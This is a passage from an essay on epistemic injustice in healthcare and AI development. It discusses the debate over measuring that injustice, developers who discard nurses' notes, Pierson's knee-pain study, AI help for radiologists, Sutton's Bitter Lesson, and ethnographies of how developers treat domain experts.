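Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, looked for such evidence in the literature on patients and clinicians and found no empirical study of how widespread epistemic injustice is in medicine. Writers on the subject nevertheless call it common and say that people with mental disorders are especially vulnerable to it. Nielsen and colleagues traced these claims to a few early articles by Havi Carel, Ian James Kidd and Paul Crichton, who had acknowledged that they lacked empirical support. Later writers often cited the articles as if they had established the claims.

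Most of the evidence consists of individual cases, which often have more than one explanation. Carel and Kidd's 2014 article opens with a doctor stitching a woman after childbirth. She says it really hurts, and nobody responds. When she asks whether he is using an anaesthetic, he says there is no need because he has nearly finished. Carel and Kidd concluded that he had not fully registered her pain or had not thought it worth a response. But a local anaesthetic would have taken at least two painful needle pricks. Nielsen and colleagues reply that if only one stitch remained, the doctor may have been sparing her pain, and in that case his fault was that he did not explain himself. The published case does not include either person's own account.

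The literature also has no agreed criterion for deciding such cases. It seems to be enough for an observer to declare an injustice without reporting the patient's view, or for the patient to complain without other evidence, and there is no rule for when the two conflict. Nielsen and colleagues argue that nobody can build a valid measure until researchers settle this. They would want the measure to cover both the patient's experience and the clinician's prejudice, because on Fricker's account testimonial injustice depends on what happens in the hearer's mind.

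They add that doctors often have good reason to ignore part of what a patient says. Carel and Kidd quoted a doctor who complained that patients say things like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts", and that he had to listen for the important things and ignore the rest. Nielsen and colleagues agree with him. They argue that prejudice in Fricker's sense is unintentional, so someone who deliberately sets a remark aside as medically irrelevant does not commit a testimonial injustice. A developer who drops a column of data because it seems irrelevant to the task could offer the same defence.

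### The replies of 2026

Two groups published replies. In one, *Recognizing epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Færge, Muldtofte and colleagues (2026) object that if researchers insist on large quantitative studies first, some kinds of suffering will count as real only once someone has quantified them. That could repeat the exclusion that the concept of epistemic injustice was meant to expose.

In the other reply, *A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"*, Byrne, Carel and colleagues (2026) concede that there are few systematic studies, and want more. But they also count interviews, formal complaints, memoirs and archives as evidence, and they deny that the lack of a good measure of something casts doubt on whether it exists. Psychologists have spent twenty years refining the Implicit Association Test, a test for unconscious bias, and some still think it adds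 nothing to cheaper questionnaires. Yet few people conclude from this that unconscious bias does not exist.

Byrne and colleagues respond to the lettuce example by pointing out that leafy vegetables contain a lot of nickel, and that eating them can cause joint pain in people with systemic nickel allergy syndrome. The syndrome affects women more than men, and they argue that medicine understands such conditions poorly in part because of prejudice against women. If so, a doctor could dismiss the complaint about the sore elbow based on the best knowledge available, and an earlier injustice would help to explain why that knowledge was so poor.

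Byrne and colleagues also point out that people often explain their behaviour with reasons that did not cause it. The doctor in the childbirth case might sincerely believe that he was sparing the woman pain, while acting on an unconscious belief that women exaggerate after giving birth. This is a fair objection to Nielsen and colleagues, who treat a deliberate decision as ruling out prejudice. But it does not establish prejudice in the original case, because the story contains no sign that this doctor held such a belief.

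Research on stigma is more useful here. Reviews have found that many health professionals hold prejudices about people with certain illnesses. In one questionnaire, clinicians say whether they would attribute a mentally ill person's chest pain to the mental illness, and widespread agreement would suggest at least a risk of testimonial injustice. Byrne and colleagues also report a large Norwegian survey in which patients who reported more epistemic injustice were lonelier and more depressed. The correlation was strong, but it does not show which came first or whether any clinician was prejudiced.

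There is good reason to think some clinicians are prejudiced against some patients, but nobody knows how often they dismiss what a patient says out of prejudice rather than haste or ignorance. Studies of patients could not settle that question for software developers, because a developer may never meet the person whose notes they discard.

### Whether a privileged profession can be a victim

Patients are ill and depend on their doctors. Professionals have qualifications, salaries and associations to speak for them, which makes them less obvious victims. Byskov gives five conditions for an epistemic injustice, the first two drawn from Fricker:

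- **Disadvantage:** the person ends up worse off, either as a knower or socially and economically.
- **Prejudice:** unfair attitudes towards the person play a part.
- **Stakeholder:** the decision that others keep them out of affects them.
- **Epistemic:** they know something relevant to that decision.
- **Social justice:** they also suffer other social injustices.

The social justice condition would rule out many well-placed professionals as victims of epistemic injustice. Byskov observes that wealthy white men dominate academic philosophy, and that efforts to include more women and minorities do these men no injustice, even if they lose influence. A prosperous cardiologist whom a developer ignores out of sheer prejudice would presumably fail the condition too. Fricker's incidental cases count against the condition. In one, scientists who scorn philosophers at a conference wrong them, even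 if the philosophers suffer no injustice elsewhere.

In *A Tale of Two Injustices*, Davis (2021) suggests another way people of high standing might be victims. Davis separates identity-based testimonial injustice from a content-based kind, in which people are targeted for what they contribute rather than who they are. Davis's examples come from academic philosophy, but the distinction also applies to developers who think that only numbers are data. They might discount a senior surgeon's written notes as readily as a nurse's. Anyone who calls this an injustice would still have to show that it was a prejudice and not a reasonable preference for data that a program can process, and the two may be hard to tell apart.

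Many professionals do not have high standing. In *Epistemic injustice in healthcare professional practice*, Hornyak-Bell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on healthcare workers as victims of epistemic injustice. They screened 4,186 records and kept 30 papers, 27 of them published since 2020. Half of the 30 were qualitative studies, most of the rest were theory or commentary, and none used quantitative methods.

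In these papers, people of higher rank tend to have more credibility. One author wrote that hospitals do not regularly consult bedside nurses, even though they work closely with patients. Another team found that social workers had a reputation as a "jack of all trades". In a study of nursing reforms, a hospital board's emphasis on measurement overshadowed what the nurses had learned by experiment, and the nurses often lacked the words to defend their knowledge in terms the board would accept. Sex and race also affect credibility. Female surgeons found that others doubted their competence, and were sometimes unsure whether their youth or their sex was the reason.

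Two philosophers argued that psychiatrists hide the role of intuition in their diagnoses because admitting it would probably damage their credibility. If they are right, even people in a high-ranking profession like medicine can have knowledge they dare not mention, and a developer who works only from the official diagnostic criteria will miss it.

The review cannot show how common epistemic injustice is among hospital colleagues. Hornyak-Bell and colleagues looked for papers that used the idea, so they would rarely have found studies of teams whose members listened to one another, though one of the 30 papers did report no evidence of injustice. They did not assess how rigorous the studies were. They also warn against treating every disagreement between disciplines as an injustice, and accept that better training or stronger evidence can justify greater authority. The papers make it plausible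 that nurses would enter a software project with less standing than doctors. But research on relations between hospital colleagues does not address whether this lower standing is why developers miss nurses' conventions.

### Three teams that discard the same notes

Suppose three hospitals each commission a program to warn staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. At all three, nurses write a note between their scheduled rounds only if a patient worries them, so even a note that says only "resting, pulse normal" is a warning. Each development team discards the nurses' notes and trains its program on pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The three programs are identical and miss the same patients.

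The first team never learned the convention. Its members read a sample of notes, found them repetitive and dropped them.

The second team knew the convention but thought nurses worried needlessly. It did not change its mind even after a colleague showed it that patients with extra notes had deteriorated more often.

The third team heard about the convention from a nurse and believed her. But the notes were full of shorthand and patients' names, and preparing them would have cost more money than the team had left.

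| Team | Fricker | Dotson | Byskov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the convention | No injustice, though perhaps a careless error | Probably none, unless the team avoided finding out | No injustice, because there was no prejudice |
| Thought nurses unreliable | Testimonial injustice | Contributory injustice | Injustice, if nurses also suffer other social injustices |
| Found the notes too costly | No testimonial injustice, because the team believed the nurse | Possibly contributory injustice | No injustice, because there was no prejudice |

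The verdict against the second team depends on the colleague's figures. Without them, its members might have been like Solomon before he went to university, mistaken but not yet prejudiced. Byskov's verdict also depends on how society treats nurses outside the project. If the notes had come from highly paid consultants who suffered no other injustice, the team would have committed no injustice under Byskov's conditions, though Fricker could still find an incidental testimonial injustice.

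The third team is the hardest to judge. Fricker's concept is about belief, and the team believed what the nurse told it. Dotson's is about whose concepts people use, and the team had the power to adopt the nurses' sound way of interpreting the notes but did not. Hornyak-Bell and colleagues accept that a tight budget can reasonably limit practitioners' influence, which would excuse the team if money was the real obstacle. That excuse would look much weaker if the team had paid a similar sum to process the doctors' letters.

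Some philosophers would judge the first team more harshly. *Inaudible and invisible* summarises work on chronic pain by De Souza Campos and De Luca-Noronha, who describe an "inquisitive inertia" in which clinicians fail to ask the questions that would draw out a fuller account. They consider it wrong to distribute such attention unfairly, even if neither of Fricker's two kinds of injustice is present. A team that interviewed doctors about their notes but never approached a nurse might have committed this wrong. If the team interviewed nobody, it was careless, but it did not favour one profession over another.

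### What a measure would need

The three programs would get the same score on any test of accuracy, so a measure of injustice has to examine how each team treated the nurses. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a general formula. They define an epistemic deficit as the gap between an ideal condition, I*, and the actual one, I:

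Δ = |I* − I|

For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable a speaker is and I is how much credibility the hearer gives them. Suppose the nurses' extra notes correctly signal trouble 70% of the time, but a team treats them as if they were right 20% of the time, so the deficit is 0.5. For contributory injustice, the deficit is the part of a marginalised group's concepts that the dominant group fails to take up. The first team would have such a deficit even though it knew nothing of the convention, so a deficit can exist without anyone being to blame.

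The formula does not distinguish too much credibility from too little. If the team treats doctors' notes as right 90% of the time and they are right only 70% of the time, the result is 0.2, although the doctors have received too much credibility. Anyone who used the formula would also have to record the direction of the gap. Quaresmini and colleagues leave the relation between deficits and excesses for future work.

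They then borrow indices from economics to describe how evenly people share a good such as credibility or influence. The Hoover index, for example, is the share of the total that would have to be redistributed for everyone to have the same amount. Suppose a project adopts eight suggestions, six from doctors, two from managers and none from nurses or pharmacists. An equal share would be two per group, so four of the doctors' six would have to move, and the index is 4/8, or 0.5.

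The index would also be 0.5 if the doctors had made all the best suggestions. Inequality is not in itself injustice, and Quaresmini and colleagues do not claim that it is. They say that deficits amount to epistemic injustice when they are systematic and shaped by identity prejudice. Calculating the index therefore does not meet Hummel's first demand, which is to show the prejudice.

The choice of index also matters. Quaresmini and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 users in two equal groups, and increased the influence of either one whole group or 50 random users. Boosting random users made attention more unequal overall, while boosting one group did more to separate the groups, which a different index detected. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would have judged the random boost worse and missed the advantage one group had gained. Because the users were simulated,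 this finding is about the indices, not any real platform.

To apply such a measure to the three teams, researchers would first need to know how reliable the notes were. They could check the notes against what later happened to the patients, but they would need help from someone who knew what an extra note meant. They would also need to know how much weight each team gave the notes, and why. To find out, they could show some developers a note under a nurse's name and others the same note under a doctor's, and ask how much weight they would give it. They could then show everyone the figures on reliability and ask again. The second team would trust the nurse's version less, even after seeing the figures. The first and third teams would probably treat the two versions alike, so researchers would have to look at the third team's spending to learn whether cost was its real reason.

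## The case for setting a profession's assumptions aside

In the examples of the blank boxes and the extra notes, the nurses were right, and a developer who listened to them would have built a better system. But professionals can be wrong, and a system trained on their judgements will probably reproduce their mistakes. Developers can sometimes avoid this by training the system on outcomes instead, meaning what later happened to people or what they report about themselves.

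Members of a profession also disagree, so a developer who wants to defer to them has to choose which ones. Some conventions began when people knew less. The people a profession serves may also suffer from its errors, as Hardalupas argued about autism tools built on the medical account alone. A study of knee pain is good evidence that an old convention can fail patients in this way.

### Knee pain and the radiologists' grade

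Osteoarthritis of the knee affects about a tenth of Americans over 60. Doctors commonly grade its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse. Another is that the scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, misses damage inside the knee. Doctors would treat the first problem with psychological or social support, and might treat the second with surgery.

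In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested the second explanation using X-rays of 4,172 American patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had answered a questionnaire that scored the pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. The team trained a neural network to predict these scores from the X-rays of 2,877 patients, then tested it on the other 1,295. The network's only input was the X-ray, so it was not given the patient's race.

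In the test group, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. To find out how much of this gap severity could explain, the team fitted an equation of this form:

pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × (severity)

Here b is the gap that remains between patients whose knees are equally bad by the chosen measure of severity. The team fitted the equation once with the radiologists' grade as the measure and once with the network's prediction, then did the same for income and education.

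| Groups compared | Gap in points | Gap left after the grade | Gap left after the network's score | Explained by the grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the network's share is 33% to 56%), but the intervals for the network's and the grade's shares do not overlap.

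Pierson's team checked whether the network had achieved this by working out a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients, but its predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race. They also retrained the network without any Black patients. It then explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. The full benefit therefore depended on whose pain the developers had recorded, as well as on training with reported pain.

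The choice of measure could affect who gets a new knee, since patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery. The team simulated a rule that offered surgery to patients with severe pain and an X-ray rated severe. When they rated the X-rays by the network's score rather than the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide or whether the extra patients would benefit.

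Nobody knows which features of the knee the network relies on. Its predictions account for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, against 10% for the grade, and more than half of the racial gap remains unexplained. Years of heavy work might mark a knee and also cause pain in some other way, so a knee image that predicts pain doesn't prove that the pain is in the knee, although that inference appears in National Academies slides about the study. But the grade clearly left out something that an X-ray contains, and a system trained to reproduce the grade would have left it out too.

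The slides also explain why developers often train on professional judgements. Every hospital's archive has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find. Developers who use whatever labels are available may therefore adopt a convention without deciding to.

### Choosing an outcome

Pierson's team set aside the radiologists' grade and used patients' testimony instead. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as a new kind of project because the team built an algorithm to remedy a health disparity. The study is hard to reconcile with the view that respecting what people know always means deferring to professionals, since the developers had to decide whether to give more weight to radiologists or to patients.

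The team did not discard what radiologists knew, either. During training, the network also had to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade itself. The training procedure minimised a total error:

total error = (error in pain score)² + λ × (sum of squared errors in the radiologists' features)

The number λ sets how much the radiologists' features count. The team included them to guide the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image, but made pain the main target.

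Pierson's team also had to decide how to treat missing entries. The project that collected the X-rays had graded most of these features only in patients who developed osteoarthritis. The team entered a zero for everyone else, assuming that patients who never developed the disease did not have these features. A team that did not know why the entries were missing might have dropped all those patients.

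Using reported pain as the label also assumes that the more a knee hurts, the worse its condition is. A developer who cared most about whether patients could walk might rank the same knees differently. An outcome is also not always a better label than a professional's opinion. Healthcare costs are an outcome, and they made Black patients look healthier than they were. Reported pain is a better label than the grade for this purpose because pain is what patients want a doctor to relieve, and a developer has to make that kind of argument for any outcome.

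A system often has no outcome to learn from, because most conditions that a chest X-ray might reveal have no definitive test. For instance, only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. Where tests exist, who gets one depends on what the radiologist recommended. The results therefore mostly cover patients whom a radiologist already suspected of being ill, and a system trained on those results would learn little about the patients radiologists wrongly cleared.

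### Radiologists with and without AI

Because of this problem, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used expert opinion as the standard for comparing radiologists with an AI system. Five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, examined 324 past cases and estimated how likely each condition was. The researchers counted a condition as present if the average estimate was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the five specialists.

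The researchers then recruited 227 other radiologists to diagnose cases from this set. They varied what the radiologists had to work with:

- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the AI's predictions
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results
- the X-ray, the predictions and the history

The AI had been through 224,316 chest X-rays in training, but used no clinical histories.

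On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists varied widely, and overall their decisions about treatment or follow-up matched the specialists' standard 73% of the time. This is a good reason not to treat any one radiologist's opinion as the profession's knowledge.

Access to the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. It improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Access to the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. A developer who thinks of radiology as interpreting pictures would leave out the clinical history.

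Agarwal and colleagues explain the disappointing effect of AI help with a model of how people combine evidence. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that a condition is three times as likely to be present as absent. In simplified form, the model is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

A perfect reasoner would set b and d to 1 and count only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so b was less than d. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

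Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, and its prediction alone would also favour disease by 3 to 1. The prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 75%. If they treat it as independent evidence, they multiply the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If they also give it only half its proper weight (b = 0.5), they reach about 5.2 to 1, or 84%, which is still too confident.

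Because few radiologists combined the evidence well, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol similarly proposed a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists in a 2025 editorial, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

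The AI's score does not show that a developer should set radiologists' assumptions aside. The AI did well because it agreed with five senior radiologists more closely than most of their colleagues did. If all five shared a mistaken convention, an AI would score higher by repeating the mistake than by avoiding it. The knee study, by contrast, could expose a fault in a professional standard because the patients' reports did not depend on that standard.

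### Other comparisons with physicians

Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes research in which AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. An average can therefore hide the doctors whom the system misleads. A later analysis of data from Agarwal's experiment found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their performance without AI predicted how AI affected them.

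Some studies measure how much an AI system helps doctors rather than whether it outperforms them. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance for physicians. This kind of trial is closer to how hospitals would use such a system than a direct comparison with doctors would be, but it doesn't show whether the system would do better alone.

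Other researchers want systems to imitate experts. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) has many authors from hospital departments of medicine, and the aim in its title comes from the profession itself. A system built this way can surpass most doctors while relying on the same background assumptions.

Radiologists also spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and the rest on activities such as talking to patients and fellow clinicians. Beating a radiologist at diagnosis is good evidence about that task, but not much evidence about the rest of what a radiologist knows.

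### The argument from general methods

Some computer scientists have a broader reason to doubt the value of expert knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have outperformed methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers build in what they know because it helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and as computing gets cheaper, a simpler method that makes better use of computing power overtakes the researchers' method.

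Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same happened in the board game Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to detect edges and simple shapes, then replaced them with neural networks that learn which features to detect.

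A developer would be foolish to ignore this record. A network that learns from enough X-rays may find important features that a radiologist would not have listed, as the one in the knee study apparently did. Sutton wants systems that can make discoveries themselves instead of containing the ones people have already made, but he does not want researchers to stop learning about the world.

A chess program can learn by playing that controlling the centre of the board is useful, but it still has to be given the rules, such as how a knight moves and what counts as a win. The meaning of a blank box on a nursing chart is more like a rule than a strategy. A larger network trained on the same misinterpreted charts would learn the wrong answer more exactly. It could correct the mistake only if it had other evidence, such as later examinations of the same patients or a document explaining the convention.

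Chess and Go also provide unlimited games with clear results, whereas patients with rare diseases are few by definition. A benchmarking study in the *European Journal of Human Genetics* (2026), which *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* cites, found that large language models were less accurate than traditional decision support tools for rare diseases. Newer models may have overtaken those tools since, as Sutton would predict, but a hospital has to choose a system based on what works at the time.

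Success with general methods may also make developers less likely to ask about the rules. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) examines the spread of the transformer, a neural network design that researchers developed for translation and then applied to images, speech and protein folding. Domain experts can tell developers which data to use, how to encode them and how to recognise a wrong output. When the same design seems to work everywhere, developers are more tempted to skip consulting these experts, whether to save money or for other reasons. For example, an engineer who adapts an image model to handle language may never consult anyone who studies language and the harms it can do.

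Fishman and Hancox-Li count members of marginalised groups as domain experts on systems that could harm them, so they think the same temptation leads developers to overlook those groups too. They consider this an ethical risk as well as a risk to accuracy. They do not measure how often developers give in to the temptation. A general method that takes little work could also free up time for talking to nurses.

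They also question how much the historical record proves. Researchers have put enormous effort into neural networks, and a rival approach would start without the software, experience or enthusiasm. When engineers applied some of the improvements made for transformers to an older kind of image network, it became competitive again. So a method's success may partly reflect how much work people have put into it. This weakens the case for any particular design more than Sutton's main claim, since the older image networks were also general methods that learned from data.

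### Recognising an assumption without deferring to it

The philosophers Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that medical AI should be subject to the authority of medical practice, as one of the tools doctors use, until medicine finds a way to incorporate the difference between their methods. They argue that doctors' authority comes from the scientific method behind their practice, which looks for causes, whereas medical AI finds statistical correlations.

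The knee study supports part of this. The network's score is correlated with pain, but a surgeon needs to know whether an operation would relieve it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients with severe pain, a high network score and a low Kellgren–Lawrence grade to surgery or another treatment. Such a trial would defer to medicine's methods but not to the grade, which is one convention within medicine and which the results might lead doctors to replace.

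Developers recognise an assumption when they know that a community relies on it and how it affects what the data mean. They can do this without deferring to the assumption, that is, without building a system as if it were true. They can also defer to an assumption they haven't recognised.

| | Developer follows the assumption | Developer departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows about it** | Asks a nurse, then counts a blank box as normal skin | Trains a network on patients' pain because the standard grade may miss something |
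| **Does not know about it** | Copies radiologists' grades because the hospital has them | Drops every chart with a blank box |

The case for setting assumptions aside supports the developer at the top right of this table. It doesn't support the one at the bottom right, who has not weighed the nurses' convention against anything. It also doesn't require developers to agree with the experts they consult. On Fricker's account, a team that listens to radiologists and then rejects their grade on good evidence does them no testimonial injustice.

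In the earlier example of 100 nursing charts, 60 had a blank box and 20 recorded a problem. Suppose a team asks the nurses and learns that a blank means normal skin. One team member knows that the redness of an early pressure sore is harder to see on dark skin, and wonders whether the nurses have missed some. The team can check this only because it first asked what a blank meant. It has a specialist examine the 60 patients with blank boxes, and the specialist finds 6 sores. The true rate is then at least 26%, not the 20% the team would get by deferring to the nurses.

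## Do developers discount what experts know?

A developer who drops every chart with a blank box may never have spoken to a nurse, or may have heard a nurse explain what a blank box means and not believed her. The program is wrong in both cases. On Fricker's account, the developer wrongs the nurse only if prejudice kept the developer from asking her or believing her. Researchers have been observing and interviewing developers since the 1990s, and their studies are the best evidence of why developers don't use what experts know.

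### A migraine program

In the early 1990s a team at the University of Pittsburgh began building a computer program to explain migraine to patients. A patient would answer questions about their headaches, and a doctor would enter the diagnosis and prescription. The program would then write an information sheet for that patient and answer follow-up questions. The team included computer scientists, a neurologist and the anthropologist Diana Forsythe.

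Buchanan, Moore and colleagues (1995) report in *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* that their team started with two assumptions. Patients would mainly want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the drugs that treat it, and they would know little about their condition. Neurologists told the team that both assumptions were correct, so the team expected to build a conventional tutoring system.

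The researchers then spent 70 hours in seven clinics and similar sites, observing 78 neurology patients, 29 of them with headaches. They also interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic and compiled a list of 166 things sufferers wanted to know.

Both assumptions were wrong. Sufferers typically knew a great deal about migraine, but their knowledge came from experience and was specific to their own lives. They most wanted to know whether they had something like a brain tumour or a stroke, and they often did not tell their doctor about this fear. In the team's ranking of patients' concerns, how their drugs worked came last. Neurologists may have missed what patients wanted to know because patients ask so few questions. In an earlier study that Buchanan and colleagues cite, doctors asked 91% of the 771 questions in 21 recorded conversations.

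The findings changed the design. The team designed the program to address the fear of a fatal illness with every user before giving instructions about treatment. The team also stopped assuming that patients knew nothing, and tried to help them apply medical knowledge to their own lives. Doctors still kept much of the control. The team planned to let each doctor remove questions from the patient's interview, and one of the program's goals was to make the patient believe the diagnosis.

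This team had believed neurologists about something that patients knew better, so it had given experts too much credit rather than too little. Its members also changed their minds when they saw the evidence, whereas a prejudiced team would have resisted it. But few teams employ an anthropologist to check their assumptions. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that developers of medical programs frequently relied on unstated assumptions about what users needed, and rarely investigated them.

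### Experts as data collectors

The strongest evidence of disrespect comes from *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022), which draws on interviews with 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. Domain experts there, such as farmers and radiologists, help collect the data. The developers treated these experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data were poor, developers blamed the experts' working habits and called the experts corrupt, lazy or non-compliant. They then tried to improve the data by disciplining them.

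Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling, because it reduces people with wide knowledge to a narrow task. They want developers to treat domain experts as full technical experts who help create both the data and the model.

A low opinion of data collectors could easily lead to a misleading system. A developer who thinks nurses are lazy would see 60 blank boxes as 60 examinations that nobody bothered to do, and would see no reason to ask what a blank means. Hearers disbelieve people they think are dishonest as well as people they think are ignorant, so a belief that data collectors are lazy or corrupt can also lead developers to discount what they know. The jurors in Fricker's example disbelieved Tom Robinson because they thought he was lying, not because they thought he was ignorant of what had happened.

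Even so, these interviews do not establish prejudice in Fricker's sense. Some data collectors may really have invented entries. Others may have been overworked, since research on frontline health workers in India has found that they face many competing demands and get very little pay for their data work. An interview with a developer cannot show which explanation is right, or whether the developer would have dropped the word "lazy" after hearing the field worker's side.

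### Data cascades

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), published a year earlier and also led by Sambasivan, gives a more favorable picture of a similar group of developers. The researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries who worked on problems such as landslide detection, suicide prevention and cancer detection.

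The researchers looked for what they call data cascades, in which a problem with the data causes further problems later, often long after anyone could easily fix it. In one example, developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them. Of the practitioners, 92% reported at least one cascade and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project. Some teams had to repeat expensive work or abandon the project.

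The 92% is a share of practitioners, whom the researchers found through developer communities, distribution lists, professional networks and personal contacts. It doesn't measure how often someone on a project ignored an expert, since a speck of dust can ruin a system even when no one has ignored an ophthalmologist.

Sambasivan and colleagues mostly blame incentives and training. The field rewards people for new models and treats data as dull work, and practitioners were poorly prepared to work with domain experts. Yet these practitioners understood that data quality mattered and showed a deep moral commitment to vulnerable groups. That commitment is compatible with the contempt that Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan found, since someone can want a system to help farmers and still think little of them as sources of information. Similarly, Chris's teacher in the television comedy wanted to help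 him but did not believe what he said about his own family.

Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025) held workshops with AI practitioners. In *Everybody knows what a pothole is*, they connect the low status of data work with Fricker's concept. They argue that practitioners often assume a label means the same thing everywhere, and so underestimate the judgement that labelling takes. But they note that engineers and researchers get little reward for data work when they do it themselves. If so, data work has low status at least partly because of the task itself, not just because of who does it.

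A task can lose status along with the people who do it, so a developer who looks down only on the task may still have inherited an old prejudice about the workers. Bennett and colleagues also describe how nineteenth-century employers hired unmarried women to operate calculating machines because they could pay them less than men. The work required constant attention, but people stopped regarding calculation as a task that took intelligence.

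### Who counts as an expert

In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers in which researchers described building a machine-learning system and mentioned experts or expertise. The researchers who built the systems often did not define "expert" and rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certification. They tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, meaning separate facts that a person can memorise and reproduce, for example by labelling data.

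An earlier version of the review, *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (Díaz and Smith, 2023), covers 96 papers and gives some counts:

| What Díaz and Smith looked for | Papers (of 96) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria for choosing the experts or non-experts | 38 | 40% |
| Experts labelled data, or supplied data about themselves | 25 | 26% |
| An expert helped decide what the system should do or how it should perform | 2 | 2% |

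The last row matters most for background assumptions. A nurse hired to label charts as "problem" or "no problem" may never learn that the developer has already dropped the charts with blank boxes. Even if all her labels were correct, the system would still be misleading.

These counts have two weaknesses. Díaz and Smith searched only paper titles, so they missed teams that worked with experts but did not mention them in the title. A team may also have talked to experts for months and left this out of the published paper.

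The counts also don't show that developers disbelieve experts. A team that uses an expert's labels as ground truth treats the expert's word as final on that narrow question. Forsythe had already noticed in 1993 that people who built expert systems trusted an expert's answers but had a poor understanding of what an expert knows. Expert systems are programs that reproduce a specialist's reasoning as a set of rules. As Díaz and Smith recount, their developers commonly consulted a single expert or a few, as if they could extract knowledge from one person and apply it anywhere.

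### Developers who changed their minds

*When the Machine Meets the Expert*, by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, reports a two-year ethnography in which researchers spent time among developers building a machine-learning system to help a large international organisation choose among job candidates. At first the developers wanted to get the hiring experts "out the loop", in keeping with the common claim that algorithms find a truth in the data that experts miss.

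By the end, developers and experts were combining machine learning with the experts' knowledge. Van den Broek and colleagues attribute this to mutual learning. As both sides worked with the technology, they began to reflect on how they produced knowledge, and the developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it.

These developers began with a low opinion of expert judgement and revised it, so that opinion was probably not a prejudice. But *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (Van den Broek, 2022), a thesis based on a three-year ethnography, describes the experts' organisation as the main client of the developers' company. The developers therefore had a strong reason to listen to the experts. Farmers who collect data for a distant company don't have that influence over its developers, which may partly explain why the two studies' findings differ so much.

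Developers can also overestimate what experts know. For *It is there, and you need it*, Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024) interviewed five people on the AI side of a large science centre and five scientists who needed their software. The scientists struggled to install it, and one described the process as "absolute hell". The developers had assumed that scientists would know how to type commands into a computer. One developer admitted that "you assume a certain background, but you are probably often not right".

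The two groups worked in the same building, but that had not been enough to teach the developers what the scientists knew. Working continuously towards a shared goal did help. The study concerns the scientists' computing skills and provides little evidence about whether developers respected their knowledge of science. But it does show that developers can misjudge experts without thinking badly of them.

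### Professionals who train language models

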